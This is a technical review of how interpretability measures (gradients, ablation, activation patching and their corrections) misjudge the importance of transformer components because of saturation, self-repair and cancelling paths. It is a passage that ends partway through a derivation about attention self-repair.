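# How saturation, self-repair and compensation distort estimates of component importance in neural networks

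## How the importance of a component is measured

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by studying its internal parts. Much of this work starts with localisation, which means finding the parts of the network that produce a given behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name or refusing a harmful request. Here, a *component* is any part whose output a researcher can change separately: a layer, an attention head, a neuron, or a single direction in an activation vector. Researchers measure how much a component matters by taking gradients, by removing the component (*ablation*), or by replacing its activation with the one it has on another input (*patching*).

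These measures often disagree. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied attention head 14 in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, an open language model. This head often adds a substantial amount to the score of the correct next word. Yet when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, the change in that score bore no clear relation to the amount the head had been adding. They suggested that, for some heads, later parts of the network may compensate for nearly all of the lost contribution. Measuring what this head adds would therefore make it look important, even though removing it may have little effect on the model's output.

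Even a single measure comes in several versions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) describes patching as a standard technique with many variants and little consensus on method. Exact definitions of the measures are therefore useful, and they require a brief description of the network's structure.

### What a transformer adds up

The networks in this report are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). To predict the next token, a transformer outputs one number, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it.

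For each position in the text the network keeps a vector, which begins as an encoding of the token there, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the *residual stream*. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds to it stays there until another layer cancels it. In the field's shorthand, a component "reads" from the stream when it takes the stream as input and "writes" to it when it adds a vector. At the last position, after the last layer, the stream is therefore

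$$r = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_n,$$

where $c_0$ encodes the token and $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are the outputs of all the components.

*Attention heads* carry information from one position to another. In notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head at position $i$ writes

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

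Here $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, the four matrices $W$ are learned, and $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. The *softmax* exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, so the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. If one score is much larger than the others, its weight is close to one, and small changes to the scores barely affect it. The heads of a layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together, so researchers can treat each head as a separate component.

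*MLP layers* (short for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time. Each consists of thousands of *neurons*. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream with an input vector of its own, passes the result through a nonlinear function $g$, and writes an output vector scaled by what comes out:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x\cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\, w^{\text{out}}_u .$$

A final *normalisation* divides the stream by its size. In the common version, RMSNorm, that size is the root mean square of the vector's entries, $\sigma(r)$. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for every token, then turns the normalised stream into logits.

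The usual yardstick for behaviour is the *margin*, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. A stock example, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works through, is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, continues it with "Mary", and the margin is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". If $d$ is the difference between the two columns of $W_U$ (with the normaliser's learned scaling multiplied in, and constant terms left out), then

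$$M = \frac{r\cdot d}{\sigma(r)} .$$

The margin has two advantages over the probability of the right answer. It isolates the choice between the two names, because a component that raises every name's logit equally doesn't change the margin. Unlike the probability, it is also nearly linear in what the components write. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) pointed out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Some papers use similar measures. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, take the logit of the model's top choice minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, take the average logit of one group of answer words minus that of another.

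### Direct effect, total effect and gradient

Since the stream is a sum, the margin is one too:

$$M = \sum_k \frac{c_k \cdot d}{\sigma(r)} .$$

Each term is what one component writes in the direction of the right answer. Suppose a researcher changes a component's output from $c$ to $c'$ and holds every other component at its original value. The resulting change in the output is the *direct effect*,

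$$\text{DE} = \frac{(c'-c)\cdot d}{\sigma(r)} ,$$

and for $c'=0$ its magnitude is the component's own term in the sum. Reading the term off in this way goes by the name of unembedding, or direct logit attribution. It needs no intervention at all, just one ordinary run of the network.

McGrath and colleagues proved that unembedding gives the direct effect if $\sigma$ stays fixed. But $\sigma$ depends on every component, including the one that changes. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the resulting error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). For each head of GPT-2 Small, they compared the unembedding estimate with the exact effect, found by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the exact effect. The difference fell to zero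 after they fine-tuned the model to work without normalisation. In an ordinary model, unembedding scores therefore indicate fairly well which heads push towards an answer, but only roughly how strongly. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by unembedding and then tests the selected ones with interventions, because normalisation and later interactions can be nonlinear.

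The *total effect* lets everything after the component respond. The researcher overwrites $c$ with $c'$ in the middle of a run, which the notation of causal inference writes as $\text{do}(c\leftarrow c')$, and the network computes all later components anew:

$$\text{TE} = M\big(x \mid \text{do}(c \leftarrow c')\big) - M(x) .$$

A component at an earlier position in the text has no direct effect on the prediction, because only attention heads carry information across positions, but its total effect can be large. Total effects are not always larger than direct effects, however, and much of the literature on self-repair exists for this reason. McGrath and colleagues began by expecting them to be larger, because removing a component should eliminate what it writes towards the answer and also damage the later components that relied on it.

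Papers differ slightly in how they distinguish direct from total effects. *HydraHead* (2026), for instance, calls an effect direct if it is measured with all later attention heads frozen but later MLP layers free to respond. Under the stricter definition above, the MLP response counts only toward the total effect.

Total effects are expensive, because each one takes a separate run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neurons-at-a-position in Chinchilla 70B, a large Google DeepMind language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. *Attribution patching*, which Nanda introduced, replaces the run with a gradient:

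$$\widehat{\text{TE}} = (c'-c)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial c} .$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component. Nanda estimated that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 for all the heads of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt. Backpropagation adds up the influence of $c$ along every path to the output, so the gradient estimates the total effect rather than the direct effect. But the gradient is only the slope at the starting point, so the estimate is exact only if the margin changes linearly from $c$ to $c'$.

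Nanda found that attribution patching is a good approximation for the outputs of single heads but a bad one for whole residual streams, where the patch is large compared with everything around it. *HydraHead* treats it as reliable for identifying the top heads but not for estimating absolute effect sizes. Baroni and colleagues used a model without normalisation layers to test whether these layers, the obvious candidates, cause the errors. On 480 prompts of the John-and-Mary kind, attribution patching on the residual stream was no more accurate in that model than in a comparably fine-tuned one that kept its normalisation. The remaining candidates are the other nonlinear parts, chiefly the softmax in attention and the function $g$ in the neurons.

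### What goes in the component's place

All these formulas contain a replacement value $c'$, and the choice of it changes the question.

In *activation patching* it comes from a matched input with a different answer. For the *clean* prompt above, a suitable *corrupted* one is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", which calls for "John". *Noising* puts the corrupted activation into the clean run and asks whether the behaviour breaks:

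$$M\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(c \leftarrow c(x_{\text{corr}}))\big) - M(x_{\text{clean}}) .$$

*Denoising* puts the clean activation into the corrupted run and asks whether the behaviour returns:

$$M\big(x_{\text{corr}} \mid \text{do}(c \leftarrow c(x_{\text{clean}}))\big) - M(x_{\text{corr}}) .$$

Heimersheim and Nanda associate noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency, and they use two logic gates to show how much the results can differ. If the behaviour needs both A and B (an AND gate), noising either one breaks it, so noising finds both. Denoising either one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If A or B alone is enough (an OR gate), noising either one has no effect because the other still produces the behaviour, while denoising either one fully restores it. A researcher who uses only noising will therefore conclude that neither of two interchangeable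 components matters.

Calling a component "sufficient" can also mislead. In another of their examples, a head in the first layer copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer reads the combination and writes "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its clean activation already reflects the head's output, but the neuron would have been useless without the head. Nanda also warns that in a symmetric pair like the John-and-Mary prompts, the margin runs from $-x$ to $+x$, so an intervention that merely wipes out all the logits gives a margin of zero and scores as half a recovery.

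Ablation does not need a matched prompt. *Zero ablation* replaces the component's output with zeros. *Mean ablation* replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. *Resample ablation*, a name some papers also use for noising, replaces it with the component's output on an unrelated input. Because a single draw is noisy, McGrath and colleagues repeated each ablation with 15 alternative prompts. If the component's output is $c=\mu+\delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average output and $\delta(x)$ is what the particular input adds, then mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, while zero ablation removes both terms. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads that emerge when further training turns a language model into a reasoning model, uses zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads is switched off entirely. It treats a large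 effect only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models (models that score answers in order to train other models), offers zero ablation for cases where no matched pair of prompts exists.

Ahmad and colleagues put the possible replacement values on one scale, where $+1$ is the component's value on the clean prompt and $-1$ is its value on the matched prompt with the opposite answer. If those values are 6 and 4, replacing the first with the second moves the component by 2 units. Zero ablation moves it by 6 units, to $-5$ on their scale, far past the value for the opposite answer. The position of mean ablation on the scale depends on the component's average value. In a linear network, zero ablation would have three times the effect of the swap, so even there "the effect of ablating this head" is an incomplete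 description without the replacement value. A real network may also behave differently when a component is that far outside its usual range.

### A worked example

If a network's output is $y = 2a + b$ and the component of interest, $a$, goes from 1 to 0, the choice of measure does not change the magnitude of the estimated effect. The gradient with respect to $a$ is 2 and the change in $a$ is $-1$, so attribution patching predicts a change of $-2$ in $y$. Ablation also lowers $y$ by 2, from $2+b$ to $b$. If $a$ is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, noising gives $-2$ and denoising gives $+2$. The direct effect also has magnitude 2, since nothing lies between $a$ and the output.

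Adding a later component that reads $a$ and writes $-1.4a$ cancels 70% of what $a$ wrote. This is called *erasure*, and Rushing and Nanda use the same proportion in an illustration. Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some neurons and heads clear the stream this way, by reading what an earlier layer wrote and writing its negative. The output is now $0.6a+b$, so setting $a$ to zero lowers it by 0.6. The direct effect is still 2, because it is calculated with the later component's output held at its original $-1.4$. The gradient includes both paths, so it is $2-1.4=0.6$, the same as the ablation effect.

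In a third network, the gradient and the ablation also give different results. The later component now writes $\max(0,\,1.4-2.8a)$ instead of $-1.4a$. At $a=1$ it writes nothing. It starts to write towards the answer once $a$ falls below one half, and at $a=0$ it writes 1.4. This is a *backup component*, which contributes little in the intact network and more once another component is removed.

| | $y=2a+b$ | with erasure, $-1.4a$ | with backup, $\max(0,1.4-2.8a)$ |
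|---|---|---|---|
| Output at $a=1$ | $2+b$ | $0.6+b$ | $2+b$ |
| Output at $a=0$ | $b$ | $b$ | $1.4+b$ |
| Direct effect of ablation | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total effect of ablation, or noising | −2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Denoising | +2 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Gradient times change, from $a=1$ | −2 | −0.6 | −2 |
| Gradient times change, from $a=0$ | +2 | +0.6 | −0.8 |

The last two columns agree on the direct effect, the ablation and both kinds of patching. A researcher with only those numbers could not tell a network in which a later component opposes $a$ all the time from one in which a later component steps in after the loss. McGrath and colleagues made the same point with a toy model in which either mechanism brings the total effect down to exactly zero. The gradient does tell them apart. With erasure it matches the ablation from both ends. With backup it is too large when a researcher takes it at $a=1$,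 where the later component is flat, and has the wrong sign at $a=0$. (Averaged over the whole path from 0 to 1 it comes to 0.6, which is the idea behind a method called integrated gradients.)

A gradient and an intervention that make the same change can give different results only if the network is nonlinear, so a gap between them is evidence of nonlinearity somewhere between the change and the output. Direct and total effects, however, can differ even in a linear network. If a head has a large direct effect and a small total effect, like the one in Pythia-410M, it may have a backup that becomes active when the head is removed, or another component may have been offsetting its effect all along. Ahmad and colleagues argue that what researchers have taken for repair is mostly this constant offsetting.

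Most disagreements between measures in real networks come from saturation, self-repair and off-distribution states. *Saturation* is a flat region of a function, such as a softmax with one dominant score, where small changes to the input barely affect the output but a large change would. The gradient there is close to zero, even though an ablation still has a measurable effect. *Self-repair* is a change in later parts of the network, after an ablation, that offsets some of the loss. For example, when Nanda zero-ablated head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 Small, later heads sharply increased their direct contributions. An *off-distribution state* is a set of internal activations unlike any that ordinary inputs produce. When an ablation creates one, part of the measured effect may come from the unusual activations rather than the loss of the component.

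## Flat gradients and cancelling paths in Pythia-12B

The simplest example of saturation has a single input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used the function

$$f(x)=1-\operatorname{ReLU}(1-x),$$

where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises with $x$ up to $x=1$ and then stays at 1. Moving $x$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1. But the gradient at $x=2$ is 0, so gradient times change predicts no effect at all.

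Their alternative, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies the average by the change:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for half the interval and 0 for the other half. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct answer, 1.

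With many inputs, the scores still add up to the change in the output, but how they divide it depends on the baseline and the path. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method of this type rests on some such choice. Patching a single component avoids most of the problem. The corrupted run supplies the baseline, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus the integral equals the patching effect whichever path the activation takes. But integrating takes several passes per component while patching takes one, so the exact integral saves no compute. Researchers therefore want a method that needs little more compute than a single gradient and still works when the gradient is flat.

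### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues looked for such failures in the Pythia family of open models, the largest of which, Pythia-12B, has 12 billion parameters. One of their prompts names Barcelona and leaves the model to fill in the country. The corrupted version replaces Barcelona with Beijing. They patched the components one at a time at every position, ranked them by the size of the effect, and compared this ranking with the one from attribution patching. They measured behaviour by the log probability of the right answer rather than the margin.

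Attribution patching did well overall and beat every other shortcut tested. Its false positives matter little because a researcher can patch the top candidates individually and discard the ones that do nothing. False negatives are worse, since a component far down the list never gets checked. Many of the false negatives were *queries* and *keys*, the two vectors whose dot product sets an attention score ($x_iW_Q$ and $x_jW_K$ in the formula for a head).

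The cause is the softmax. If a patch changes one key, the attention weight on its position is

$$A=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $s$ is that position's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. The slope of this curve is $A(1-A)$. At $s=8$ the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.0003. Suppose the patch lowers $s$ to $-2$. The weight falls to 0.12, a change of $-0.88$, but slope times change gives $-0.003$, which is about 260 times too small. Starting from the other end works much better here: the slope at $s=-2$ predicts a rise of 1.05, and the true rise is 0.88. If both ends lie on flat parts of the curve, neither gradient is any use.

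Kramár and colleagues repaired the estimate by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query,

$$\widehat{\text{TE}}=\big(A_{\text{patched}}-A_{\text{clean}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial A},$$

where $A$ is now the whole vector of attention weights and $M$ stands for whichever measure of behaviour the researcher uses. In the example, the first factor contains the true change of $-0.88$. Keys take more work, because each key affects the weights of every later query, and the obvious calculation grows with the cube of the prompt length. But changing one score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to one another, so the new weight on the patched position determines all the rest. With this shortcut the repair costs less than two forward passes for all queries and keys together. On the city prompt it accounted for most of the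 improvement among attention components.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A component's total effect is its direct effect plus its indirect effect through later layers. In the previous section's erasure example, these were $-2$ and $+1.4$, and the gradient gave the total exactly because that network was linear. Real networks are nonlinear, so the gradient gets the indirect effect slightly wrong. If the two effects nearly cancel, that small error can be as large as the total effect.

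For example, a direct effect of 12.2 and an indirect effect of $-11.2$ give a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 8%, the estimated indirect effect is $-12.1$ and the estimated total is 0.1, which is 90% too low.

Kramár and colleagues measured the ratio of direct to total effect for the three neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching had missed most badly and that their second repair recovered. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two neurons fit well with the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. If their direct and total effects have the same sign, overstating the indirect effect by 23% and 9% respectively would bring the estimated total effect to zero. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect paths, and its ratio isn't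 evidence for or against that.

The second repair, *GradDrop*, breaks the cancellation up by blocking one layer at a time. For each of the $L$ layers, it sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero and computes a new estimate $\hat I_\ell$ for every component. The score averages the absolute values:

$$\hat c=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell\big| .$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking a component's own layer always gives zero. Pythia-12B has 36 layers. Suppose the indirect path in the example runs through only one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 12.2, and blocking any of the 34 others leaves the faulty estimate of 0.1, so the score is $(12.2+34\times0.1)/35\approx0.45$. This is less than half of the true effect but more than four times the original estimate, which may be enough to get the neuron checked.

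GradDrop helps find important components, but its estimates of their importance are biased. With perfect gradients, it would give this neuron a score of 1.3 instead of 1, because blocking the cancelling layer always adds some of the direct effect. It also needs one extra backward pass per layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the extra computation. It helps less when averaging over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend combining GradDrop with the softmax repair, a method they call AtP\*, for single prompt pairs. For averages over many prompts, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

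Important components may still be missing from the top of the list after both repairs. To check for these, they patch random subsets of components and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any component outside the top of the list. The check assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up, and they show that interactions between components bias it in proportion to the share of components in each subset.

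### How weak the agreement can be

Kramár and colleagues compared ranks. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) had compared the scores themselves in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, though for edges instead of whole components. An *edge* is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component's input. In a small model that completes Python documentation strings, attribution scores were weakly related to patching scores ($R^2=0.27$).

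They took the slope of the fitted line, 0.531, to mean that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are. They had direct evidence of this for the largest outliers. As they moved an edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the margin rose steeply and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the final change. The gradient can therefore underestimate an effect if the run starts on the flat part of a curve and overestimate it if the run starts on the steep part. But the factor of two is doubtful as a general rule. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52. If theirs is an ordinary least-squares line, a slope of 0.53 then implies that the two sets of scores have almost the same spread and that the slope is low mainly because the points scatter.

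Despite this, keeping the edges with the largest attribution scores recovered known circuits better on two of three tasks than ACDC, an algorithm that prunes edges by actual patching. Evidently, a method can pick out the right edges without estimating effect sizes accurately. But the comparison depends on circuits that people worked out by hand, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are imperfect.

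They also pointed out that the choice of behaviour measure can make every gradient zero. KL divergence, a common choice, measures how far the altered model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It is never negative and is zero for the unaltered model, so the unaltered model is at a minimum and the gradient for every component is zero there. Using the margin avoids this problem.

### A second-order correction

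If the gradient fails because the function curves, the natural next step is to measure the curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the patching effect around the starting activation $a$, with $\delta$ as the change:

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi(\delta).$$

The first term is attribution patching. The second contains the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, and $\Phi$ is the remainder. If the curvature changes by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance, the remainder is no larger than $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$. Computing $H$ is impractical in a large model, but computing the product $H\delta$ takes only one more backward pass.

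The second-order term also gives a warning signal, the *reliability score*:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}.$$

A reliability score near zero means curvature barely changes the estimate, and a score near 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. In one GPT-2 Small example, head 11 of layer 4 has the seventh-largest patching effect on the John-and-Mary task, at 0.77. Attribution patching gives it 0.17 and ranks it 27th. Its reliability score is 1.3, and the correction raises the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

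For large changes a single correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also split $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and recompute the gradient and the curvature at the start of each. The bound on the remainder then shrinks by a factor of $K^2$. They measure accuracy by the average error on the five heads with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
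|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, John-and-Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, John-and-Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John-and-Mary | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

Five second-order steps take the same number of backward passes as ten steps of integrated gradients. Across nine model-and-task pairs, Zhang and Wang found no significant difference between the two methods on seven and a small advantage for the second-order method on two. They also report that on the hard Pythia-410M task, five second-order steps gave a lower error than 35 steps of integrated gradients (18.0% versus 18.5%). But integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with only ten steps, so the extra steps made it worse, when smaller steps should bring it closer to the exact answer. Both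 methods also level off near 41% error on the Gemma facts task, so something besides too few steps probably contributes to these errors.

Exact patching takes one forward pass per head, so ten backward passes per head take more compute than patching exactly. A second-order correction saves compute only if one calculation covers all heads at once, as Zhang and Wang describe for their one-step version. But each head's share of $H\delta$ then includes its interactions with all the other patched heads as well as its own curvature.

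### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the part of the network after the component, and that earlier repairs such as AtP\* fall short because they deal only with local nonlinearity. For their main evidence, they compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the final score. Across three model families, the final score's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.04$). Using the local curvature as a correction produced errors above 750%.

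This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two curvatures have different units. By the chain rule, the local curvature has to be multiplied by the gradient of the score with respect to the neuron's output, and the tested local correction omits that factor.

Another of their results suggests the opposite for neurons. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35% when they patched the input to a neuron's activation function and 4% when they patched its output. Both patches have the same effect on the rest of the network, so the difference must come almost entirely from the neuron's own nonlinearity. Kramár and colleagues had patched the output for this reason. The conclusion does hold for attention head outputs, where all the nonlinearity is downstream and the correction reduced the median error from 4.1% to 1.1%.

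The direct comparison with AtP\* isn't decisive either. Zhang and Wang found an error of 2.9% for AtP\* on attention heads and 1.0% for their own method, but they wrote their own version of AtP\* because no official code exists. They describe its GradDrop step as suppressing components whose activation region changes, and list it as needing a single pass, whereas the original GradDrop blocks whole layers in turn and needs a pass for each.

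### The correction on saturated functions

In the function from the start of this section, the curvature at $x=2$ is zero, just like the gradient. One second-order step therefore still predicts no change. Five steps begin at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, where the gradients are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Each step moves $x$ by $-0.4$, so the total is $-0.8$, and the true change is $-1$. The error bound doesn't apply here because it requires a smooth function and this one has a corner. But the attention weight from the earlier example is smooth, and a single step fails there too:

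| | $f(x)$, from $x=2$ to $0$ | Attention weight, from $s=8$ to $-2$ |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −1 | −0.88 |
| Gradient times change | 0 | −0.003 |
| One second-order step | 0 | −0.02 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.8 | −0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, ten midpoints | −1 | −0.88 |

The reliability score for the attention weight is 5, which clearly flags the estimate as unreliable, but the correction this should trigger recovers only about 2% of the change. For $f$ the score would be zero divided by zero. Zhang and Wang set it to infinity whenever the estimate is zero, so this estimate is flagged too. Adding a slight slope removes the flag. For $f(x)+0.01x$, the gradient estimate is $-0.02$ and the true change is $-1.02$, yet the reliability score is exactly 0, which marks the estimate as trustworthy. A score that uses only derivatives at the starting point can't detect a drop that begins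 further along.

Exact measurements are the obvious safeguard. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that, on a given prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. The method patches a small, representative sample of components and adds their median error to the estimates for all unpatched components. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

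The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

This method improves the estimated sizes of effects but does little to find components that attribution patching has missed. It adds the same number to every unchecked estimate, so their order doesn't change, and a saturated neuron with an estimate near zero gets patched only if the sample happens to include it.

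Zhang and colleagues also tried learning a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts. This cut the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual prompts, but raised it by 52% on the John-and-Mary task in one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

### Benchmarks for whole circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests circuits rather than the single components discussed so far. A method scores every edge in a model, then the evaluators keep the best-scoring edges and corrupt the rest, repeating this for circuits of different sizes. One measure, CPR, is higher when circuits produce the right answer more strongly. It can exceed 1 because a circuit without the edges that oppose the answer may give a larger margin than the whole model. The other, CMD, measures how far the circuit's behaviour departs from the full model's, so lower is better.

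Zhang and Wang ran their method on six of the benchmark's model-and-task pairs:

| | GPT-2 Small, John-and-Mary: CPR | CMD | Gemma-2-2B, John-and-Mary: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching on edges | 1.19 | 0.035 | 1.28 | 0.045 |
| With integrated gradients | 1.83 | 0.032 | 3.29 | 0.054 |
| Five second-order steps | 2.24 | 0.025 | 2.15 | 0.054 |

The five-step method beat both alternatives on both measures in five of the six pairs. In the sixth, Gemma-2-2B on the John-and-Mary task, integrated gradients had the highest CPR and plain attribution patching had the best CMD, so the choice of measure can change which method ranks first.

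Unlike the version above, the integrated gradients in this table move all the components from clean to corrupted together. This needs only a few passes for the whole model, but it mixes each component's effect with its interactions. A test of circuits should include those interactions, because many edges change at once. However, a method designed for circuits can be worse at estimating the effects of single components. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) designed GIM for circuits in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. In 12 of Zhang and Wang's 13 comparisons, GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on the most important single heads.

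More recent work applies these tests to smaller parts of the network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses RelP, which replaces gradients with other propagation rules, and reports that it works well for individual neurons and for edges between whole heads and layers in Llama 3.1. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) extends the benchmark to neurons and sparse-autoencoder features (directions that a separate network learns in order to break activations into simpler parts), and retunes the older gradient methods before comparing them.

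### When the patching score is the wrong target

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) provides a case where it is questionable to treat an intervention as the truth and the gradient as an approximation to it, as most of these comparisons do. Ye trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists than those in training. For each of the 20 heads and MLP layers, Ye compared the drop in accuracy after ablation with the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the component's weights. This gradient measures sensitivity to small changes in the weights, so the result doesn't test attribution patching, which uses the gradient with respect to activations.

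The two rankings agreed fairly well for reversal, with a rank correlation of 0.72, but poorly for sorting, where it was 0.27. The correlation was negative in one of the ten sorting models. Ye calls components with a large gradient and a small ablation effect "Gradient Bloats", and concludes that the gradient overstates their importance. In the sorting models, removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

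Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but 14 is the ratio to the average single loss, not to the sum. Ye counted 35 such heads across the ten models, or 3.5 per model on average. If the joint ablation covered all of them, the single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the real loss was still around four times that. The heads were important as a group, but ablating them one at a time concealed this because the remaining heads could compensate. Their large gradients were arguably a better guide to their importance than the single ablations were.

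A more accurate approximation to single-component patching wouldn't have found these heads. AtP\*, integrated gradients and the second-order correction are all designed to approximate the patching score, so they also reproduce its false negatives. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that patching gives low scores to components whose loss is made up for by later parts of the network, and that their own evaluation can't detect these additional false negatives. GradDrop may catch some of them by accident, since blocking a later layer also blocks its compensation.

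## Attention that shifts to a duplicate source

Sometimes the gradient and the effect of a single ablation are both close to zero for something the output depends on. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, the paper that introduced GIM, traces one such case to the softmax in attention. Suppose a head gives three positions the weights [0.5, 0.5, 0] and their values are [1, 1, 0], so its output is 1. Removing only the first attention score (lowering it until its weight is zero) changes the weights to [0, 1, 0], and the output stays at 1. It also stays at 1 if only the second score is removed. Removing both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

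Edin and colleagues call this *attention self-repair*. The attention weights must add up to one, so the softmax moves the lost weight, here to a position with the same information. No later part of the network has to respond, as it would with a backup component.

The problem affects only queries and keys, which determine the attention scores. Changing the first value from 1 to 0 while keeping the attention weights fixed lowers the output to 0.5. A component that supplies the information at a duplicated position therefore still gets credit, while one that makes the head attend to that position gets almost none.

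### Why the gradient is also near zero

Let $z$ be the output logit, $a_j$ the attention score of position $j$ and $s_j$ its weight. Let $g_j=\partial z/\partial s_j$ be the effect on the logit of extra weight on position $j$. Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial a_j}=s_j(1-s_j),\qquad \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_j}=-s_ks_j\quad(k\neq j).$$

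By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\Big((1-s_j)\,g_j-\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,g_k\Big).$$

Because the weights add up to one, $1-s_j$ equals the sum of the other weights. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

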